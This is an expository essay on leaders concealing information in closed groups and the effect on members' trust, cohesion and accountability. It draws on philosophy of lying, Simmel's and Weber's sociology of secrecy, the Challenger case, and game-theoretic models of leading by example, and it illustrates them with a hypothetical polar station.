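# Concealment of information by leaders in closed groups and its effect on institutional trust

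## What leaders conceal, and what it means to trust an institution

Leaders of organisations often know things that their members do not, and sometimes they deliberately conceal them. Governments run weapons programmes that most of the staff could not describe. Companies plan redundancies months before telling the workforce, and some religious movements reserve doctrines for senior members. Researchers in sociology, economics, psychology and law have asked whether members go on trusting an organisation that conceals things from them, whether they hold together, and whether anyone can still hold the leaders to account. The answers depend heavily on definitions, because writers use "secrecy", "deception" and "trust" in several different senses.

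### A station with a failing well

A hypothetical case helps distinguish the terms. A research station houses 100 people through a polar winter, and no aircraft can land for another 120 days. The water comes from a well melted into the ice. The director and her four deputies have learned that the well is failing, and that it and the storage tanks will yield another 360,000 litres in total. The crew uses 6,000 litres a day, or 60 litres per person, so the water will run out in 60 days. The other 95 people do not know this.

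The director and her deputies form an inner circle, the few who share the information. If they intentionally keep it from the rest by any means, that is concealment. The director might leave the well out of her weekly bulletin. This is withholding, which is concealment by silence, without a false or misleading statement. If the cook asks about the water, she might answer that the tanks were full at the last inspection. That is true, but the inspection took place before the well began to fail. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) calls this paltering, the active use of truthful statements to give a misleading impression, and treats it as a form of deception separate from both omission and false statement. The director would be lying if she told the cook that the well was working normally.

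According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the most widely accepted definition of a lie has four conditions: a person makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to someone else, and intends that person to believe it. Silence does not meet the first condition unless people have agreed beforehand that it will count as an answer. A cook who repeats a director's false assurance in good faith is not lying either, because the cook believes it, so one lie from the top of an organisation can reach everybody through people who are telling the truth as they know it.

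Some philosophers count withholding information with intent to deceive as lying. Others ask whether it is even deception, since the crew already assumed that the water was fine and the director only did not correct them. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, whose 1977 paper the encyclopedia discusses, would say that she deceived the crew by omission. Their critics reply that keeping people ignorant is different from causing them to believe something false. Carson, in *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, also separates withholding from lying and from deception. Researchers can study the effects of concealment without settling this dispute, but it does affect how to read a survey, because employees who say that management lied to them may mean that it withheld information.

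Three neighbouring ideas are easy to confuse with concealment by leaders. Privacy covers a person's own life. If one of the deputies is going through a divorce and tells nobody, the crew has no claim to know. The legal scholar David Pozen sets such matters aside as personal secrets in his study of government secrecy, Pozen (2010), in *Deep Secrecy*, though he grants that some private facts bear on a person's fitness for office. (A director who was losing her sight would be a harder case than a deputy's divorce.)

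Confidentiality is concealment under a rule that everybody knows. The station's doctor keeps medical records closed, but the crew knows that the records exist, who may read them and why. People also use the word for concealment that no such rule covers, as when a director stamps the well log "confidential". Toegel, Levy and Jonsen (2022) interviewed 35 executives about promoting projects behind the scenes for *Secrecy in practice*. They often asked about "confidentiality" instead of "secrecy", because "secrecy" sounded like an accusation.

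Knowledge hiding starts with a request, as when a plumber asks a deputy for the well log and the deputy plays dumb. In *Legitimating Organizational Secrecy*, Clarke, Higgs and Garavan (2024) contrast this with organisational secrecy, in which people collude to conceal something and nobody has asked about it because nobody outside knows there is anything to ask about. Their usage is narrower than that of the organisation theorists Jana Costas and Christopher Grey, who include any continuing, intentional concealment among people in an organisation. Knowledge hiding and organisational secrecy can occur together at the station, where the deputy hides knowledge from the plumber to protect the larger secret.

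### Shallow and deep secrets

It matters a great deal whether the 95 know that the director is keeping something from them. The sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele drew the standard distinction between shallow and deep secrets in 1988, and Pozen builds on it. An employee who knows that her boss held a closed meeting about her performance, but not what anyone said, faces a shallow secret. If she doesn't know the meeting took place, the secret is deep. For Scheppele, the two differ morally because only a person who knows that there is a gap in her knowledge can decide whether to ask, search or prepare for the worst.

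Real secrets rarely sit at either extreme, so Pozen places them on a continuum and judges their depth by four things: how many people know, what sorts of people they are, how much they know, and when they learn it. At the station only five people know, and all are managers. Telling the doctor would add only one more, but the doctor has a separate duty to the crew's health and might argue for rationing where a fifth deputy would not. Timing matters because people can't influence a decision that has already been made and carried out. If the crew learn about the well only when the tanks are empty, they have nothing left to decide. A secret can also be deeper for some people than for others. This one is shallower for the plumber, who suspects something and whom a deputy has forbidden to open the log, than for the cooks, who suspect nothing.

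Pozen admits he cannot fully resolve one difficulty, which is that a secret can seem shallow when it is described in general terms. Everybody at the station knows that machinery breaks and that directors do not announce every fault, so in those terms the failing well is hardly a surprise or a deep secret. His answer is to ask whether what people already knew gave them meaningful notice of what was concealed. The well is a deep secret by that test, because knowing that pumps sometimes break would not lead anyone to conclude that the water will be gone in two months.

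The crew's trust depends more on whether they know or suspect that there is a secret than on what the secret is. While they suspect nothing, they have nothing to resent, and Pozen accepts that a deep secret does no direct damage to social trust while it stays deep. Once they suspect something, they begin to judge the director on what she might be hiding. She can also create a shallow secret deliberately, by announcing that the plant has a problem and that she will report on it on the first of the month. Either way, the crew doesn't know what the secret is, but the announcement gives them a date on which to hold her to her word.

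Exposure happens when the crew learns of the concealment from someone other than the director, as when a mechanic reads the log and tells people in the dining hall. The crew then knows both about the well and that she kept it from them. Pozen expects more outrage and alienation after a deep secret than after a shallow one, because people feel duped when a revelation comes without warning. He also suspects that deep secrets may be more prone to leaks. An unhappy insider can argue about a shallow secret with many colleagues without revealing its content, whereas an insider to a deep secret may have no one to tell except the newspapers. He calls these points speculative, and they rest on reasoning and a few examples, so they need testing through the surveys and experiments.

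### What closure changes

A closed group is hard to enter or leave, and its members learn most of what they know about it from inside. The station is an extreme case. Submarine crews, monasteries, weapons laboratories and some companies are closed to lesser degrees.

When people cannot easily leave a group, a common sign of distrust disappears. Employees of an open firm who stop believing the management can resign, and the firm can count the resignations. At the station, everybody stays and turns up for work. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) point out in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* that people cooperate without trust when they have no alternative, or when they expect someone powerful to punish misconduct. Obedience in a closed group is therefore poor evidence of trust. People who haven't been told about a danger also bear its full consequences, because they cannot leave.

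Before exposure, the shortage of outside sources helps keep the secret deep, since no newspaper, rival or neighbour is looking at the well. Afterwards, it leaves the crew dependent on the people who misled them. The director now says that rationing will be enough, and only her own figures could confirm it. In an open society, a citizen who stops believing one source can turn to another. Close contact works against secrecy, at least in small groups, because people who eat at the same table may notice when four deputies stop talking about the plant.

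### Trust and trustworthiness

Mayer and colleagues define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, in the expectation that they will do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control them. It rests on judgements of their ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is competence within a particular domain. Benevolence is the wish to do you good, apart from any profit in it. Integrity is adherence to principles you find acceptable, and people infer it largely from whether someone's actions match their words. Mayer and colleagues also include a general propensity to trust, which varies from person to person, so two crew members can reach different judgements from the same facts about the director.

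Exposed concealment can lower some of these judgements and leave others unchanged. The crew may think the director as capable an engineer as before. They will probably think less of her integrity, since the log contradicts what she told the cook. They may disagree about her benevolence, because she could have been trying to spare them a fright or to avoid a mutiny. A survey with a single question about trust would combine all of this into one number. It would also fail to show that trust is specific to a domain. The crew might let her repair the well but not believe her reports on the repair.

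Institutional trust is willingness to rely on an organisation's offices, rules and procedures, whoever holds the posts. A rough test is whether the crew would believe the next director's water bulletin. Mayer and colleagues built their model for two specific parties, each able to act by choice, so it needs some adapting for institutions. Ability then means that the inspections find faults, benevolence means that the rules serve the crew, and integrity means that the people in office follow the rules when doing so is inconvenient.

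Some evidence suggests that trust in procedures and trust in people affect each other. Mayer and Davis (1999), in *The Effect of the Performance Appraisal System on Trust for Management*, followed employees' trust in top management for 14 months and found that it rose when the organisation introduced an appraisal system that employees found more acceptable. Employees' judgements of management's ability, benevolence and integrity accounted for the link. Still, the two kinds of trust can move in opposite directions. If the mechanic found the log because a station rule required a monthly check, the crew may rely more on the rule and less on the director.

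None of this says whether the trust is deserved. Trustworthiness is a fact about the director or the station; trust is an attitude of the crew. The arithmetic of the well shows how far the two can diverge:

| Day on which the director tells the crew | Water left (litres) | Days until the aircraft | Ration per person per day (litres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 360,000 | 120 | 30 |
| 30 | 180,000 | 90 | 20 |
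| 45 | 90,000 | 75 | 12 |

If the director says nothing, a researcher who surveyed the crew on day 29 might find trust as high as ever, even though the crew had already lost nearly a third of the ration they could have had. If the director speaks on day 0, trust in the management may well drop at once, but everyone has more to drink. A fall in trust can be the correction of a mistake, so whether trust fell and whether the group is worse off need separate evidence.

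The divergence can also favour the director. Suppose the deputies repair the well on day 5. Silence has then done little harm, and an announcement would have frightened 95 people about a fault that was soon fixed. Pozen gives a similar case, in which a public health agency learns of a new virus, does not yet know how dangerous it is, and says nothing for a time to avoid panic. If the virus proves harmless, the decision may look right. He objects that the secret-keepers have also decided, alone, what counts as a good outcome. Some of the crew might have preferred to worry for five days if it gave them the chance to store some water.

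### Cohesion and accountability

Cohesion is members' attachment to the group and their readiness to stay and act together. Accountability is the duty and practice of explaining decisions to someone who can check the explanation and impose consequences. Cohesion and accountability need not rise and fall together.

On day 29 the crew holds its midwinter feast, and cohesion is excellent. There is no accountability for the well, because nobody who could question the director knows there is anything to ask about. Pozen argues that deep secrecy nullifies outside oversight rather than merely inhibiting it, leaving only the secret-keepers' good faith. Suppose the agency that funds the station then hears about the well, demands daily readings and suspends the director. Accountability rises sharply, but cohesion may collapse as the crew divides over whether she was protecting or endangering them.

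Each term also has to be defined in relation to particular people. Sharing a secret tends to bind the people who share it, an idea that goes back to the sociologist Georg Simmel, so the inner circle may grow closer while becoming more distant from everyone else. Accountability can also extend to some people and not others. Clarke and colleagues cite a Swedish pharmaceutical company where trade union representatives took part in discussions of how to carry out redundancies, on condition that they did not tell employees that any were coming. This allowed someone outside management to question the plan, but not the employees who stood to lose their jobs.

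### The secrets that leave no record

The evidence on these questions varies widely in kind. Sociological theories and formal models propose mechanisms by which concealment might hold a group together or break it apart, and fiction and thought experiments help show what people think a leader may justifiably hide. Laboratory experiments can assign concealment at random, which allows firm conclusions about cause, but the participants are usually strangers with little at stake. Surveys measure trust in real institutions, as do natural experiments, in which an event reveals a secret to some people and not to others. Case histories and insider testimony, including from people at AI companies, describe high-stakes situations in detail but lack a comparison group.

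Researchers can study only those real secrets that somebody exposed, disclosed or let them see. Pozen concedes that any study of deep secrets kept by the state has to wait until the information has emerged, and that nobody can tell how the known secrets compare with those that remain entirely unknown. The known ones are unlikely to be a fair sample. If unhappy insiders are a main source of leaks, the record will over-represent secrets that troubled the people who kept them. A director who quietly repaired her well on day 5 may appear in no history of concealment. The record also misses harmful secrets, because a successful secret can hide the harm it did, and the victims may put it down to bad luck.

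Interviews have this problem too. Toegel and colleagues interviewed 35 executives, 28 of whom had promoted projects in secret themselves and described it after reaching senior posts. The first ten interviewees all worked for one petroleum company, and those conversations were so delicate that the researchers looked for the next twenty in different firms.

Clarke and colleagues interviewed 13 senior managers of a British insurance company every three months for a year, 52 interviews in all, while the managers concealed a plan to cut about 55 jobs. According to an earlier draft of *Legitimating Organizational Secrecy*, they had approached the company to study the dilemmas that managers face during large changes, the company chose whom they could speak to, and they turned to the concealed redundancies only once the interviews had begun. The interviews are a rare record of how an inner circle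 justifies its actions to itself. The study did not measure employees' trust during those months, which would have been hard to do because asking employees about the secret would have revealed that there was one.

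## Sociological theories of secrecy inside groups

Georg Simmel (1906), in *The Sociology of Secrecy and of Secret Societies*, set out many of the ideas that sociologists still use about secrets in groups. He treated secrecy as a form a relationship can take, whatever the secret is about, and thought it neither good nor bad in itself. His main cases were conspirators, Freemasons and initiatory cults, whose members hide together from the society around them. His ideas can also apply to leaders who hide things from members if the inner circle counts as a small secret society inside the group, but several of them need adjusting.

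### Trust between knowledge and ignorance

Simmel defines confidence as a hypothesis about someone's future conduct that is sure enough to act on. Trust requires partial knowledge of the other person, because complete knowledge would make it unnecessary and complete ignorance would leave no basis for it. The amount of knowledge needed depends on the relationship. A merchant selling grain needs to know only whether the buyer can pay, because custom, institutions and public opinion make the rest predictable, but he needs to know a business partner's character. The grain sale comes close to institutional trust, since the merchant relies mostly on the arrangements around the buyer.

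On this view, some ignorance is a normal part of trust, and a leader does not wrong members merely by withholding some information. Problems arise when members misjudge how much they don't know. The crew of the polar station think they know enough about the water to rely on the director, but they lack the one fact that would change their minds.

Simmel adds in a footnote that people can have faith in someone without evidence, and that this faith can survive proof that the person is unworthy. He thought it existed in pure form only in religion, but he suspected that ordinary trust contains a little of it. If he was right, some members will stand by a leader no matter what is exposed.

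Georg Simmel expected lies to do more damage in modern societies than in simple ones, because modern life depends on many claims that people can't check for themselves. He also observed that people tolerate dishonesty much more easily in strangers than in those closest to them. Members of a closed group are vulnerable for both reasons, since they depend on claims they can't check and hear them from people close to them.

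In Pozen's view, a deep secret does no direct damage to trust while it stays deep. According to Simmel, even such a secret changes the relationship, because the person keeping it behaves differently, even if the other person never notices why. The two views are compatible, since a director who starts avoiding the cook's table has changed their relationship even though the cook trusts her as much as before.

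### What a shared secret does to the people who share it

People enjoy having something partly because others do not have it, and Simmel thought this especially true of knowledge. Children boast "I know something that you don't know", and the boast works even when they have made the secret up. He says people just as often wrongly assume that whatever someone hides from them must be important. A leader can therefore gain standing from a trivial secret.

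Sharing a secret also gives people practical reasons to stay together. The few who can join are hard to replace, so they treat one another with care. A quarrel might end in betrayal, so each has a selfish reason to keep the peace. Isolation from outsiders also leaves fewer rival loyalties to fight over. Simmel mentions an English statesman who attributed the cabinet's strength to its secrecy, and adds that a small group reaches agreement more easily when nobody is watching.

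But the confidence that such a group needs is fragile. Members can judge a colleague's courage or competence by results, but someone who has kept a secret for years may still carelessly reveal it. Telling is also tempting, because people feel the full superiority of knowing a secret only when they reveal it. Simmel describes how some groups trained their members to keep silent. One order in the Molucca Islands forbade novices to speak to anyone for weeks. The druids of Gaul made pupils memorise sacred songs, in some cases for twenty years, so that they learned reticence before they had much to reveal. The druids also banned writing the songs down, and Simmel noticed that a member who left would therefore lose the knowledge for good, since no book outside the group contained it. Guarded knowledge can thus give members of a closed group a reason to stay.

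### Grades, cells and unknown chiefs

Many secret societies admit members in stages. Simmel explains this as protection, because newcomers have little to betray and form a buffer between the core and the outside world. *Hidden Centres* (Kloosterman, 2009) describes the Illuminati, who used this method extensively. Adam Weishaupt, a professor of canon law at Ingolstadt, founded the order in 1776, and at its height it had between 1,000 and 2,000 members. Only a hidden inner circle knew its final aims. Members of the lower grades did not know that the highest grades existed, and their superiors let them think the order's aims were less radical than they were.

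This closely resembles a leader concealing information from members, and it suggests why grades work so well for that purpose. Someone who has just learned one secret feels like an insider and has less reason to suspect there are others.

Other societies divided information among members of the same rank. The Omladina, a Czech order that became known through a trial in 1893, had leaders called "thumbs", each with four "fingers". The first thumb knew all the other thumbs, but they did not know one another, and a finger knew only the fingers under the same thumb. This practice, called compartmentalisation, gives each member only the information their task requires. It limits what the police can learn from one arrest, and it also prevents members from comparing what the leader has told each of them.

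In some secret orders, members did not know whom they were obeying. Simmel's example is the Guelphic Knights, an Italian order of the early nineteenth century. Each of its supreme councils had six members who did not know one another and communicated through a mediator called "The Visible". Simmel expected obedience to a hidden leader to be more absolute, even without the leader's personal charm, because members could not see the leader's human limits. They would feel subject to a power "nowhere to be seen, but for that reason everywhere to be expected". He does not compare obedience under visible and hidden leaders, so this remains a conjecture.

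His example for responsibility was the committees of the United States House of Representatives. He wrote that they settled most legislation in secret and that the House nearly always ratified it, so voters could not hold a representative to account for the proceedings. He thought the same applied to any board or faculty that meets behind closed doors, whether or not its members intend to escape blame.

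### Official secrets

In *Economy and Society*, published posthumously in 1922, Max Weber argued that officials have power because they know things that other people do not. Some of this knowledge comes from technical training, which outsiders could also acquire, and the rest comes from files that only officials can read. Weber called the official secret an invention of bureaucracy and thought that officials defended it far beyond the areas where it served a purpose, such as diplomacy. In his view, a poorly informed parliament suits officials because it cannot contradict them.

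Officials can leave a ruler in as weak a position as a parliament. Weber recalls that when Frederick the Great ordered the abolition of serfdom, his officials ignored the orders as the ideas of an amateur. So the person at the top of an organisation may be among those kept out of its secrets, and the inner circle may sit lower down. In *Parliament and Government in a Reconstructed Germany* (1918), Weber proposed to remedy this by letting parliamentary committees cross-examine experts under oath with the officials present. Simmel said little about remedies, but he observed that governments had begun publishing their debts, taxes and army sizes without the harm that earlier rulers feared.

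### Information that nobody set out to hide

Sometimes the people who need to know about a danger never hear of it, although nobody has decided to keep it from them. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this structural secrecy in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals in a booster joint had failed in the cold. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had argued against launching, but their managers overruled them after a teleconference with NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. The senior officials who approved the launch did not learn of the argument.

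The presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident suspected managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center of containing serious problems instead of reporting them upwards. After studying the records for years, Vaughan concluded that the managers had followed the reporting rules as they understood them. She found that engineers had gradually come to treat damage to the seals as acceptable. Each level of review received a shorter summary than the level below it, written in specialised language, and the safety offices depended for information on the people they were supposed to check.

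Structural secrecy differs from concealment in that it requires no intention. The difference affects both blame and remedy, since dismissing a manager does not change a reporting form that has no space for doubts. From outside, though, the two can look identical, because in both cases people at one level knew of a danger and people at another did not. A member who learns this afterwards may reasonably feel deceived.

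A direct question can sometimes distinguish deliberate silence from accidental silence. If the plumber asks for the well log and somebody hands it over, the earlier silence may have been a clerical accident. If a deputy forbids him to open it, intention is hard to deny. Investigators can look for similar signs, such as an instruction to keep something out of the minutes. Some cases are still mixed. A leader can deliberately design report forms so that bad news is left out before it reaches her, and then truthfully say that nobody told her. She has concealed the information through the design of the forms, even though the staff who fill them in conceal nothing.

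### Formal, informal and open secrets

Jana Costas and Christopher Grey brought several of these ideas together in *Bringing Secrecy into the Open* (2014) and the book *Secrecy at Work* (2016). They wanted to study the activity of keeping secrets, and objected that earlier research on organisations had concentrated on the information and on whether hiding it was useful or justified. People keeping a secret have to decide who may enter the room, lower their voices when a colleague walks past, and remember who has been told. By doing this every day, they draw and redraw a line between insiders and outsiders and learn who they are in the organisation.

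Formal secrecy relies on official rules such as classification, passes and non-disclosure agreements, while informal secrecy relies on norms and personal trust, as when a manager tells a friend something "between ourselves". The two often conflict, because a formal rule may forbid the confidences through which colleagues show trust, and a person who refuses to gossip may seem unfriendly. An open secret is something people know but may not acknowledge, whereas with a shallow secret they know only that something is being hidden. If the whole crew had heard about the well but nobody dared mention it at a meeting, the director would still face no awkward questions and so would not be held accountable.

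Costas and Grey built their account largely from cases that others had described. It is a good guide to what an observer should look for, but it does not estimate how strong any of these effects are.

### From the secret to its effects on the group

These theories explain most of the steps by which a leader's secret affects the members. The first step occurs in the inner circle, where the secret gives the director and her deputies a sense of distinction and a motive to stay on good terms and tell nobody else. If each person who knows about the well has a 1 per cent chance of letting it slip in any week, independently of the others, five people have a 67 per cent chance (0.99 to the power of 40) of keeping the secret for eight weeks, about as long as the water lasts. Ten people have a 45 per cent chance, and twenty have a 20 per cent chance. The assumption of independence is crude, given Simmel's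 point that companions help one another to keep silent. Still, each additional confidant adds risk, even one as useful as the doctor, who could have planned the rationing.

How everyone else reacts depends on what they notice. If the secret is deep, they treat the director as before. If they learn that the managers are hiding something, they may defer to people who evidently know more, as Weber's ill-informed parliament has to, or they may resent the secrecy. Simmel thought these two reactions were closer than they look, because schoolchildren who envy a clique concede that it is worth joining. He does not say what leads people to defer or to resent. One plausible factor is the prospect of admission. A junior member of the Illuminati could hope to rise to the next grade, whereas a cook at the station has no such hope and so has more reason to be resentful.

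The same half-knowledge also produces rumour. Simmel observed that people tend either to ignore what they don't know or to greatly exaggerate it. He cites the Orange societies of nineteenth-century England, which others suspected of planning to use force because they avoided public discussion. After the Bavarian government banned the Illuminati and published their papers in the mid-1780s, at least 50 publications discussed the order within about five years, and some radicals feared that the Jesuits had captured its leadership. Kloosterman also reports the historian J. M. Roberts's judgement that what people believed about secret societies always mattered more than what the societies did. A leader usually can't deny a rumour convincingly without revealing the information she is hiding.

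Finally, fewer people can correct her. The crew cannot point out a mistake in figures they have never seen. The deputies can, but they have a reason to let small disagreements go, because a serious quarrel might end with one of them telling the crew. If a deputy has misread the gauge, the error can therefore last as long as the secret does. Simmel also noticed that a group acting in public has to claim that its aims benefit everyone, and that having to make this claim limits how selfishly it can behave. The inner circle acts in secret, so it lacks this restraint.

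None of these steps is inevitable. Secrecy creates the opportunity for the last one by removing critics, but a careful leader might still make no mistakes.

### Mushroom collectors

*Secrecy, Trust, and Dangerous Leisure* (1996), by Gary Alan Fine and Lori Holyfield, draws on Fine's fieldwork with the Minnesota Mycological Society, a club of amateur mushroom hunters. Over three years he went to meetings, joined trips to the woods, interviewed about two dozen active members, read documents and ran two surveys. Collectors guard the location of their favourite sites. They also rely on one another's expertise to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones, and a mistake can be fatal. Fine and Holyfield argue that both practices help to hold together a club that cannot pay its members or compel them to stay.

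The study supports Simmel's claim that secrecy and cohesion can coexist in an ordinary group. It can't establish how much the secrecy contributed to the cohesion, because it covers only one club and doesn't compare it with a similar club without secrets. People who enjoy each other's company may just be more willing to tolerate secrets.

Other differences between the club and a group with a secretive leader probably matter more. The club's secrets are shallow, since everyone knows that collectors have private sites and many people have their own. No inner circle controls these secrets. Most importantly, the collectors hide where the good mushrooms grow but teach each other which ones are deadly, whereas the director of the station keeps the danger to herself. The club's cohesion is therefore not evidence that the station's would last.

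### Testing Simmel

The first problem in testing Simmel's theories is that he often uses them to explain opposite outcomes. He held that secret societies need strong central leadership, and cited the Waldensians, a medieval religious movement that went underground, lost its unity and declined. The Freemasons are decentralised and did not decline, but he attributed their modest influence to the same lack of central leadership, so it is hard to imagine a decentralised society that he would have accepted as a counterexample.

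*A Test of Simmel on the Secret Society* applied Simmel's ideas to the Sons of Freedom, a sect among the Doukhobors of British Columbia. The organisation had recently collapsed, so the theory needed limits. The paper proposed, among other additions, that a group may become disorganised if it keeps up secrecy after the original purpose has gone, or if it has no clearly recognised enemy. Members may also become detached from reality if children are taught one picture of it inside the group and meet another outside. These additions qualify the idea that secrecy strengthens a group, and suggest that the benefit depends on members believing in a threat. However, they are based on explaining a single collapse after it happened, and the same case could support many other additions.

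In *A Reexamination of Simmel's "The Secret and the Secret Society"*, Hazelrigg (1969) reviewed Simmel's model and the main attempt to test it, and restated the essay as nine propositions. The restatement was useful because Simmel moves so freely between definitions, anecdotes and causal claims that it is hard to tell which findings would count against him.

Bonnie Erickson's *Secret Societies and Social Structure* (1981) made the comparison Simmel had not, examining six secret organisations that operated under risk, including the prisoners' underground at Auschwitz. She argued that people in danger recruit those they already trust, so the organisation takes the shape of their existing relationships. On this account, some secret organisations are hierarchical because those relationships were, and others have no reason to be. Six cases can't show how common each pattern is, but they count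 against a general rule that secrecy produces hierarchy. They are also a reason to check how an inner circle formed before attributing its loyalty to the secret, since a director's deputies may be close because they had already spent three winters together.

Simmel claimed that secret societies arise everywhere in response to despotism, but the encyclopedia article *Secret Societies* points out that some of them support the existing order through the fear they inspire.

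### Where the theories disagree

The theories predict different outcomes in several situations that a researcher could look for or create. Two of the comparisons below extend a theory beyond the cases its author discussed. One involves Émile Durkheim's tradition, which traces the bond in secret societies to the emotion members share during ritual. Boyko (2019), in *The Mystery and the Social*, argues that this tradition confined the study of secrecy to ritual, and prefers Simmel's theory because it applies to any practice of passing on guarded knowledge.

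| Situation | One prediction | A rival prediction |
|---|---|---|
| The secret turns out to be trivial | Simmel: it still gave its holders status | Weber: it gave them little power, since it had no bearing on decisions |
| The inner circle shares the secret by memo, without ceremony | Simmel: a bond forms anyway | Durkheim's followers: the bond is weak or absent |
| The group comes under greater threat | Simmel: leadership becomes more centralised | Erickson: the structure follows ties of trust that already existed |
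| The organisation abolishes its secrecy rules | Weber: outsiders can challenge officials more effectively | Vaughan: much information still fails to arrive |
| Everyone learns the secret, but nobody may mention it | Simmel: the holders lose their distinction | Costas and Grey: the rule of silence goes on controlling people |

The fourth row matters most in practice. An organisation that suspects its leaders of concealment can open its files and protect people who speak up, and if Weber is right, this will help a good deal. If the problem is the one Vaughan described, the files may contain every relevant fact, but in a form that nobody outside the engineering group would recognise as a warning.

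## Formal models: when a leader's private information helps or harms the group

Simmel and his successors described how secrets affect relationships but did not quantify the gains and losses. Economists have modelled the narrower question of whether a group does better or worse when one person knows more than the others about a shared project. They specify what each person knows and what each gains from every choice, then look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no one would gain by changing only their own. A model can't show that real groups behave this way, but it makes clear which assumptions a conclusion depends on.

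Most of these models start from free riding. When everyone shares the benefits of work, a member bears the full burden of his effort but receives only part of what it produces. Members therefore hold back from work that would be worth doing for the group.

### Leading by example

Hermalin (1998), in *Toward an Economic Theory of Leadership*, distinguishes leaders, whom people choose to follow, from authorities, whom they have to obey. In his model, only the leader knows how productive the team's effort will be. She also gains when the others work harder, so she has a reason to call every project a good one, and they have a reason not to believe her.

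A leader can convince her followers that a project is good by doing something that would not be worth doing if the project were poor. *Leadership in Teams*, an experimental paper on this theory, describes two such signals. In leading by example, she works hard where the followers can see her. In leading by sacrifice, she gives up part of her own payoff.

In Hermalin's game, the followers can work out the true return from the leader's effort, so the return does not stay secret. Later writers disagree about why the group then does better than it would if everyone had known the return from the start. Bolton, Brunnermeier and Veldkamp (2008), in *Economists' Perspectives on Leadership*, say that the leader's signal encourages the followers to work and so overcomes their tendency to shirk. Komai (2007), in *Leading the Ignorant*, says that only the leader works harder. Komai's account fits the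 logic of the game better, because followers who have worked out the true return will do what they would have done if somebody had told them. Any extra effort therefore has to come from the leader, who must overwork to be believed.

### A leader who reveals only part of what she knows

Komai, Stegeman and Hermalin (2007) found in *Leadership and Information* that a leader can stop followers from free riding by keeping some of her information to herself. In their model, the group's members are rational, and no contract or order binds them. The leader differs from the others only in having exclusive access to the information. Each person either takes part or doesn't. Apart from a degenerate outcome, the model has a single equilibrium, in which the group does everything worth doing.

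An example with invented numbers illustrates the argument. *Leading-by-example and signaling in voluntary contribution games* (Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund, 2007) presents a two-person model with the same logic, and its laboratory subjects largely behaved as the model predicts.

A leader and four followers may each join a project at a cost of 10. Anyone who joins receives *r* and gives each of the other four members *b*. Three states of the world are equally likely:

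| State | *r* | *b* | Joiner's own gain, after the cost of 10 | Gain to the whole group from one person joining, after the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0 | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| Middling | 7 | 3 | −3 | 9 |
| Good | 16 | 3 | 6 | 18 |

If everyone knows the state, everyone joins when the project is good and nobody joins when it is middling or bad. Staying out is sensible when the project is bad but wasteful when it is middling, because each person's joining would then be worth 19 to the group (7 to the joiner and 12 to the others), nearly twice what the joiner gives up. If all five joined, each would finish 9 ahead. But any one of them would do better by staying out and collecting 12 from the others' joining, so the project fails.

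Now suppose only the leader sees the state. She moves first, and the followers see whether she joins but not the state itself. They know the table, including what she stands to gain or lose.

If she joins only in the middling and good states, followers who see her join can infer that *r* is either 7 or 16. The average is 11.5, which is more than the cost of 10, so they join too. When she stays out, they know that the state is bad and stay out as well.

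The leader has reason to do what the followers expect. In the middling state, her own participation loses her 3, but her joining leads four followers to join, and each adds 3 to her payoff, so she gains 9. In the bad state, she would lose 10 even if everyone followed her. The group now carries out both worthwhile projects and avoids the bad one. Averaged over the three states, each member gets 9, compared with 6 under full information.

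On these numbers, the followers have no reason to object to their ignorance. Roberto Weber (2015) makes the same point in *The Economics of Effective Leadership* about a worker who comes in for the weekend after seeing that the boss will be there, without knowing how useful the work will be. Still, each follower does best when he alone knows the state. If only he learned that it was middling, he would stay out and get 12 instead of 9. If all four followers learned it, they would all stay out, and so would the leader. The arrangement is therefore fragile in a group where people talk.

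The secrecy in the example is limited, because the followers know that the leader has seen something they haven't, and they allow for it. The leader may not even be concealing anything. Komai points out that a leader's information can be too complicated to explain or impossible for others to verify, in which case she leaves her followers ignorant without intending to.

### How much ignorance helps

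In the example, people can only join or stay out. Komai let members choose how much to contribute, which makes the benefit of ignorance smaller and less certain. The leader either publicly endorses the project or doesn't. The followers can't see how much she contributes, because the amount would reveal the return. Everyone learns the true return in the end, and a leader who endorsed a poor project loses reputation.

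In Komai's numerical example, each member has 1.25 to divide between the project and private use, and the project's return is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. When all members know the return, they contribute only if it is above 0.8, and they contribute 0.0269 on average. If only the leader knows it and she endorses projects with a return above 0.76, followers contribute 0.0273 on average, a gain of just over 1 per cent. If she endorses only those above 0.8, the gain is about 3 per cent.

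These gains can easily turn into losses. With a threshold of 0.7, Komai's formula gives an average contribution of only 0.0221, well below the figure for full information. An endorsement is then weaker evidence of the project's quality, so followers give less after seeing one, even when the project is excellent. The break-even threshold is about 0.75. Komai's theorem therefore guarantees higher average contributions only when the leader loses enough from a bad endorsement.

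Kyriazis and Lou (2023), in *It's Not Always the Leader's Fault*, found another way well-informed followers can be hard to lead. Nobody in their model can free ride, because people who stay out get nothing. The payoff from joining is the quality of the project plus the share of the other people who join, minus 1. With a leader, two followers and a quality of 0.2, everyone gains 0.2 if all three join. If one follower stays out, the other two people each lose 0.3. A follower therefore wants to join only if he is confident the other follower will.

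When the followers' own information is vague enough, the leader's decision to join a project outweighs it, and they all join too. When their information is accurate, each has to guess how the others will react to theirs, and fear of being left alone can keep them out of a project they all know to be good. The leader may foresee this and stay out too. Kyriazis and Lou say their result supports the earlier work on informed leaders, but warn against concluding that followers should always be kept uninformed, since a leader may need to learn from them.

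### When the leader has a stake of her own

So far the leader has wanted what an average member wants. Suppose instead that she receives a private bonus of 15 for joining, perhaps because a sponsor pays her for every project she starts. She now gains 5 by joining in the bad state even if nobody follows her, so she joins in every state. The followers therefore learn nothing from her joining. Because the average *r* is about 7.7, which is less than 10, they ignore her.

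The followers then miss the good project as well as the middling one. They receive only the payoff from the leader's joining, which is 3 in each of those states, or an average of 2 over all three. With the same leader and full information, they would average 7 because they would join in the good state. Secrecy therefore lowers each follower's average payoff by 5 under a biased leader, whereas it raised the group's average payoff by 3 per person under an unbiased one.

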